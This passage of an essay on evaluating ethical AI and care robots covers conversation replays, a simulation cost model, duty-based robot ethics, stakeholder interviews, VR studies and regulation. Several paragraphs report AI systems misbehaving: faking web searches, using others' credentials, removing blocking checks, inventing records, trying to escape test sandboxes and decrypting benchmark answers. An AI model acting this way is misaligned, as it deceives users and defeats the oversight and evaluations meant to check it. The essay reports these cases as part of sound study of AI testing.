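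Real use had also exposed a fault OpenAI wasn't looking for. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for the answer. Williams and colleagues show that an audit of replayed conversations would have found this "calculator hacking" before release, but they did that analysis afterwards. For GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the test software and the real service. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replayed answers with a different pipeline from the one that serves real users, which they have since corrected.

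Replays can also miss rare harms. If a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, a million replays have only about a 10 per cent chance of including it. Ruling out that rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30 million replays without a failure.

The method also depends on having the records. Outside researchers can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, but forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. A care home has no such archive. Recording residents to create one would extend to them the privacy problem raised by the robot that films Mr Kelly in his bedroom.

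### Harmful conduct without victims

Another drawback of observing a system in use is that its failures harm real people. In a simulation, testers can let misconduct continue without anyone being hurt. Arnold and Scheutz give the example of a rescue robot that earns credit for each injured person it reports and discovers that it can earn more by injuring healthy people. A tester could watch it do this in a simulation and shut it down before it was used around real people.

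OpenAI also has auditing agents that use a lot of computing power to search for such failures. According to Infobae, the agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were blocking their progress, and invented records without telling the user. Such audits can show that a model is capable of something. But as РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* explains, the results depend on the auditors' access and resources and don't show how often a problem occurs in real use.

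Simulated tests are safe only while the simulation is isolated. A simulated robot can't injure anyone because its arm exists only in software, but a language-model agent acts by sending commands, and it sends the same ones in a test as it would at work. If the test computer has a working connection to the outside, a harmful command can do real harm. Some of the models in OpenAI's audits tried to leave the isolated environment to recover lost data.

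Missing or inconsistent tools can reveal a test, so testers have a reason to leave a model connected to live systems. But an unreleased model with that access could leak private information or damage something during the evaluation, which is the kind of harm the evaluation is meant to prevent. To avoid this risk when they replayed the work of programming agents inside OpenAI, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools. With no additional help, it imitated them poorly. A judge that saw a real and a simulated continuation side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, when the imitating model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code, past responses from the tools, and read-only versions of network services.

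Read-only access prevents an agent from changing anything outside the test, but it can still let information in. On a web research benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to find the benchmark's answers online and decrypt them instead of doing the research, which harmed no one but spoiled the measurement.

A simulation for testing a care robot has to include the robot's telephone. If a tester simulated the ward, the residents and their emergencies but left the robot's calling system connected to the real nurses' station, a night of 200 simulated collapses would call a nurse away 200 times from real residents who needed her.

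## When does it pay to simulate first, and what should follow?

Suppose a company has several designs for a care robot. It can send each one straight to a user study, or simulate it first and study only the designs that pass. The simulation adds a cost for every design and saves the cost of a user study for every design it rejects. Whether it pays depends on five quantities:

- *s*, the cost of simulating one design;
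- *u*, the cost of one user study;
- *b*, the share of designs that are flawed;
- *d*, the probability that the simulation rejects a flawed design;
- *f*, the probability that it rejects a sound one.

The simulation rightly rejects a share *bd* of all designs and wrongly rejects a share (1 − *b*)*f*. The company pays for a user study only for the rest, so the expected cost per design is:

cost = *s* + *u*[1 − *bd* − (1 − *b*)*f*]

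Without the simulation, the cost is *u*. Simulating first is therefore cheaper when:

*s* < *u*[*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

In an invented example, a user study costs $20,000, a simulation costs $1,000, and 60 per cent of designs are flawed. The simulation catches 70 per cent of the flawed designs and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the sound ones. It therefore rejects 46 per cent of all designs, which saves an average of $9,200 per design in user studies. Including the cost of the simulation, the expected cost per design falls from $20,000 to $11,800.

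Out of 100 designs, 60 are flawed and 40 are sound. Of these, 18 flawed designs and 36 sound ones pass the simulation, so a third of the designs that pass are flawed. A company that skipped the user study because its robot passed the simulation would be taking a large risk.

Simulating first also protects participants, who encounter 18 flawed designs instead of 60. If a flaw could injure or humiliate someone, that protection may be a good reason to simulate first even when doing so saves no money.

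### When a cheap simulation wastes money

The condition counts rejecting a sound design as a saving, because the company no longer pays to study it. A simulator that rejected everything would easily meet the condition but leave the company with no robot. A better measure is the company's spending per sound design that gets through. The table assumes that the user study never makes a mistake, and keeps every figure except *d* as before.

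| Share of flawed designs the simulation catches | Expected cost per design | Flawed share of designs sent to the user study | Cost per sound design found |
|---|---|---|---|
| no simulation | $20,000 | 60% | $50,000 |
| 70% | $11,800 | 33% | $32,800 |
| 30% | $16,600 | 54% | $46,100 |
| 10% | $19,000 | 60% | $52,800 |

In the last row, the simulation rejects flawed and sound designs equally often, so a pass is no evidence that a design is sound. The company still spends $1,000 less per design, but only because it discards a tenth of its designs at random. Each sound design costs more than it would without the simulation. With these figures, the simulation has to catch more than about 18 per cent of flawed designs to be worth running.

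Even the good simulator can lose the company money if sound designs are valuable enough. It saves $8,200 per design after its own cost, but it wrongly rejects 4 per cent of all designs. If the company abandons every rejected design, the loss from these errors exceeds the saving once a sound design is worth more than $205,000. Developers usually revise rejected designs instead, which reduces the loss.

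Whether simulating first saves money also depends on what the user study and the simulator cost. If the company asks people about the robot in a cheap online survey, simulating first may save nothing. With the good simulator, a $1,000 simulation pays only if the user study costs more than about $2,200. The cost of building the simulator is spread over the designs it tests, so one that cost $50,000 to build and almost nothing to run would pay for itself by the sixth design, counting each revised version as a new design.

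A company needs at least rough estimates of *d* and *f* to calculate any of this. If it only studies the designs that pass, it will never find out how many sound ones it has rejected, so it should occasionally send a rejected design to a user study. It can also plant known faults, such as the reversed minus sign, in a sound design and count how many the simulation finds, though this measures *d* only for the kinds of fault it plants.

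The single figure for *d* is also an average across different kinds of flaw. Suppose 42 of the 60 flawed designs have faulty rules, which the simulation always catches, and the other 18 speak to residents in a humiliating way, which it never catches. The simulation catches 70 per cent of the flawed designs, but all those it misses have the same kind of flaw. The user study should then concentrate on how the robot treats people, because repeating the simulated cases with volunteers would mostly confirm what the company already knew.

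### From software to a robot on the floor

Anderson and Anderson have applied one method in software, in simulation and on physical robots, so their work shows what each stage can test. *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* gives every action a number for each moral duty, positive if the action fulfils the duty and negative if it violates it. Suppose a patient refuses his medicine and will come to harm without it. Notifying a nurse scores 1 for preventing harm and −1 for respecting autonomy, while keeping quiet scores −1 and 1. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives (2, −2), which means that notifying scores 2 higher on preventing harm and 2 lower on respecting autonomy.

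Their program GenEth learned from ethicists' verdicts how large such differences have to be. Under the principle it found for medication, the robot should notify if any of these is true:

- notifying is better by at least 1 on preventing harm;
- notifying is better by at least 3 on benefit to the patient;
- notifying is at most 1 worse on harm, 3 worse on benefit and 1 worse on autonomy.

The patient above meets the first condition. Suppose instead that the tablet would only have made him more comfortable. In invented scores for this case, notifying makes no difference to harm, is better by 2 on benefit and is worse by 2 on autonomy. None of the conditions holds, so the robot respects his refusal.

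Testers can check this principle without a robot. In the Andersons' ethical Turing test, five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions and agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88 per cent. That figure probably overstates the program's performance, because 60 per cent of the questions came from cases it had learned from and one of the ethicists had worked on the project.

A robot on a ward can do more than notify someone or keep quiet. The slides *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) show a robot using seven duties to choose among six actions. The table shows four of the duties, as the other three score 0 for every action in the example.

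| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready for work | Do good to the patient | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| charge the battery | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| remind the patient | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| engage with the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| warn the patient | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| notify the overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| look for a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot reminds the patient, the only action that honours a commitment. Adding up the scores would have left reminding, charging and looking for a task tied at −1, so the result depends on the learned principle as well as the scores.

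Those numbers change during the day, and testers can use a simulated robot to check whether they change sensibly. In a scenario that Anderson and Anderson describe, a resident who is busy talking says he will take his medicine later, and the robot accepts this. When he ignores a second reminder and will soon be in pain, the robot tells a nurse. A tester could run this scenario hundreds of times, with the battery draining at different rates, to see whether the robot ever leaves to charge while the resident is waiting. Testers need a physical robot to find out whether its microphone picks up the word "later" in a noisy lounge.

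*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes implementing the method in both a simulated and a real robot. The Andersons had already run a prototype on a physical Nao some years before, so their work did not simply progress from simulation to hardware. Building a rough physical version early can be sensible, because it shows designers which problems, such as the noisy lounge, their simulation has to include.

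Michael Anderson has since worked with TIAGo, a mobile robot with an arm. In *Ethics in robotics*, an interview with the robot's manufacturer, PAL Robotics, he says that nobody should put a robot into a situation where the ethics are still unclear, and that "the ethics should come first". On this view, testing begins before there is any software to simulate, and the Andersons start by asking ethicists.

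### Asking the people affected

Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, thinks the Andersons asked the wrong people when they consulted ethicists for their earlier system. Ethicists disagree more than experts in other fields do, and she thinks a moral decision has to be justified by the concerns and interests of those it affects. In elder care, these are mainly the people receiving care, their relatives and their carers. She also finds the system's three principles (autonomy, doing good and avoiding harm) too coarse, because they don't separate physical health from mental well-being and they leave out dignity and privacy. Residents also weigh these values differently. For example, some would be glad if a robot checked on them when they hadn't moved for a while, but others would be annoyed.

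Her argument supports the serious objection that designers who simulate first will simulate only the problems they already imagine. Nallur makes a similar point about rules, which cover only the situations the designer anticipated. If the same designer writes both the rules and the test scenarios, whatever is missing from one will probably be missing from the other, and the robot will pass the test. More runs won't help, because *d* is zero for a problem that never comes up in the simulation. The older people who watched videos of the Parkinson's robot correcting a patient in front of his caregiver noticed such a problem immediately.

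In Anderson, Anderson and colleagues' *Towards Moral Machines* (2021), Susan Anderson argues that humans are prone to unethical behaviour and that machines should do better, which is a reason not to simply build in what people say they want. A resident might want the robot to ignore a neighbour he dislikes, for example. People may also ask for too little. Misselhorn discusses old people who feel useless and believe they don't deserve certain treatment, and a survey would record their low expectations as preferences. She proposes discussing these views with them in interviews or focus groups, with ethicists taking part but not deciding for them. This seems the better way to divide the work, since an ethicist can question an unfair wish but can't know without asking whether a resident minds being corrected in public.

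Designers can interview people first and still simulate later. Misselhorn's plan starts with interviews to find out which values matter. Researchers then write scenarios in which those values conflict, and programmers write software that can recognise each user's priorities. Finally, the robot asks its user to choose between options in a range of scenarios and adapts to the answers. A simulated trial would fit well just before that last step, when the software exists but no resident depends on it.

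Schicktanz and colleagues combine user studies and simulation in their dementia-care project. They base their simulation on models of how people behave and on interview statements about values, and they add visual displays so that others can see the effect of changing a setting. They point out that developers of technology for older people often assess its ethics only once a prototype exists. By then, a resident can say that she dislikes the robot, but the company may no longer have the money to change it. An early simulation gives her something specific to react to while the design can still be changed.

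Interviewing people first doesn't guarantee that the simulation will reflect what they said. The smart watch's autonomy score, for example, didn't count the calls to a nurse that some people with dementia objected to. Designers should therefore show the scores to the people they interviewed and ask whether they match what those people meant.

In the earlier calculation, if such interviews revealed enough missing problems to raise the share of flawed designs caught from 30 to 70 per cent, the expected cost per design would fall from $16,600 to $11,800. The company would therefore save money if the interviews cost less than $4,800 per design.

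The objection is right about questions such as privacy, dignity and whom the robot should tell, where designers don't yet know what would count as harm. They should talk to the people affected before they simulate anything. But they already know, without interviewing residents, that a robot shouldn't leave a resident on the floor. Where everyone agrees on the harm and a realistic trial would be dangerous, designers can reasonably simulate first. They can also simulate first to find programming errors, which residents would have no reason to suspect and which might harm them before anyone noticed.

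### Role players before residents

After a simulation, testers can bring people in gradually, starting with those who aren't vulnerable. In *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023) proposed a sequence of tests like this for an ethics challenge at a robotics conference, but didn't run them.

Their case concerns Mohammed, a care-home resident with breathing problems and depression. He misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks the robot to help him relax and to fetch his bag from another room. The robot offers him chewing gum that is within reach, and when he insists on the bag, it infers that he wants the cigarettes that may be inside. It then has to decide whether to refuse and how to word the refusal. Guide dogs learn to disobey a command that would lead their owner into danger, and Paster and colleagues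 call the robot's version of this "intelligent disobedience".

The plan begins with a simulation in which the programmers enter the goals of the robot and the resident by hand, and the only output is whether the robot would fetch the bag. The second stage is a video game in which one participant plays the resident and another plays the robot, using the resident's medical profile. A game can reach many players online, and the researchers would measure how long the players take to settle each request and how satisfied the "resident" is. In the last stage, people improvise the scene in a physical room and then fill in a questionnaire about the robot.

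The later stages could catch the robot misreading why Mohammed wants the bag, a mistake the simulation would miss. Paster and colleagues admit that the bag might contain a phone he wants for entertainment. If the programmers have told the simulated robot that he wants to smoke, it can't misread him. A player free to decide why he wants the bag might be thinking of the phone, and would be baffled by a lecture about cigarettes. In the physical room, testers could also see whether a refusal embarrasses him in front of other people.

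However, this plan doesn't require any of the participants to be residents. Unlike Mohammed, a volunteer playing him isn't depressed and can go outside for a cigarette afterwards. So residents would have to try the robot before any care home relied on it, perhaps with harmless requests and a member of staff close by.

Paster and colleagues also concede that their method assumes Mohammed shares the robot's concern for his health, when he may prefer to smoke. Even if the robot performed well in all three stages, that wouldn't settle whether it is entitled to refuse him. The home should discuss that with him and the other residents before the programmers enter anyone's goals.

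### What virtual reality adds

Virtual reality falls between a simulation and a physical trial because the participant is real, but a headset simulates the surroundings and the danger. Testers should learn more from it than from a written story if people react differently when they can see and hear what is happening.

Niforatos, Palma and colleagues (2020), in *Would you do it?*, compared virtual reality with paper. They recruited 60 people at a Czech university, nine in ten of them students. Half faced five versions of the trolley problem, each with a different person alone on the side track. On paper, they ticked a box to say whether they would pull the lever. In virtual reality, they watched six people walk onto the tracks, heard the train coming and could pull the lever with a gesture. Everyone did both the paper and virtual reality tests, and the researchers varied the order.

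The participants pulled the lever in 76.7 per cent of cases on paper and 82 per cent in virtual reality. With 30 people and five cases each, that is 115 and 123 decisions out of 150. The published test statistic implies that 12 decisions changed between the two versions, 10 towards pulling the lever and 2 away from it, so most stayed the same. The difference was statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than it appears because the test treated all 150 pairs of decisions as independent when each person contributed five.

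The other 30 participants had to decide how to question a man who had hidden bombs in public places. They chose physical torture 7.5 per cent of the time in virtual reality and 2.1 per cent on paper. They chose a mixture of methods 8.8 per cent of the time in virtual reality and 0.8 per cent on paper. The ticking clock in the virtual room may have made the emergency feel more real. But a room with a table of instruments and a virtual suspect also resembles a video game, where people do things they wouldn't do elsewhere. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so it doesn't show that the virtual answers are closer to what people would really do.

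The earlier studies that Niforatos and colleagues summarise don't settle the matter either. Navarrete and others put 365 people through a virtual trolley problem and got results similar to those of large surveys. Patil and others found people more willing to sacrifice one person for several when the dilemma was shown on a computer screen than when it was described in text. Francis and others found that people's hearts beat faster when they had to decide whether to push a man off a virtual footbridge than during control tasks. Virtual scenes can evidently affect people strongly, but people may not react to them as they would in real life.

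All these experiments tested people's choices, not a machine's. *TrolleyMod v1.0* (2019), a modified driving simulator, records what a human driver does in a dilemma and also lets a program drive, so a tester can compare the two in the same scene. However, it has the same limitation as the Moral Machine. The car speeds up by itself and the driver can only swerve left or right, so neither the person nor the program can show good judgement by braking. The experimenter can also add invisible barriers to make a collision unavoidable.

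For a care robot, virtual reality would be most useful for situations that testers can't stage safely. A volunteer could lie on a virtual bathroom floor and describe how it felt when the robot came in, or when it didn't. Testers should treat the answer with caution, because in the evacuation experiments people abandoned a faulty robot in an on-screen simulation but followed it in a real corridor. If a design does well in virtual reality, it is worth testing with a physical robot, though testers should expect some of the results to change.

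### What regulators ask for

Regulators of driverless cars have faced the same question. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of a global technical regulation, No. 26, and a parallel UN regulation (Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The manufacturer has to make a safety case (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026), which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

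S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* lists simulation, track tests and real-world tests among the credible methods the rules require, along with monitoring once the cars are in use. It presents these as kinds of evidence, without a fixed order, so a manufacturer can return to the simulator when a road test reveals an unforeseen situation. Builders of care robots should do the same when problems arise on the ward.

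The date the rules take effect is less clear. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that the regulation would enter into force in about a month. A United Nations treaty notice (2026) refers instead to the date in the regulation's text, and exempts countries that have given notice that they disagree with the regulation or do not intend to apply it on that date.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also leaves the order open. Article 60 lets developers test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions at any time before they go on sale, without requiring a simulation first. Developers need an approved plan and, as a rule, participants' informed consent. They may test for up to six months, extendable once by another six. People must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Some of a care robot's mistakes don't meet that last condition, because staff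 can cancel a mistaken alert but can't undo the robot's failure to send a needed one.
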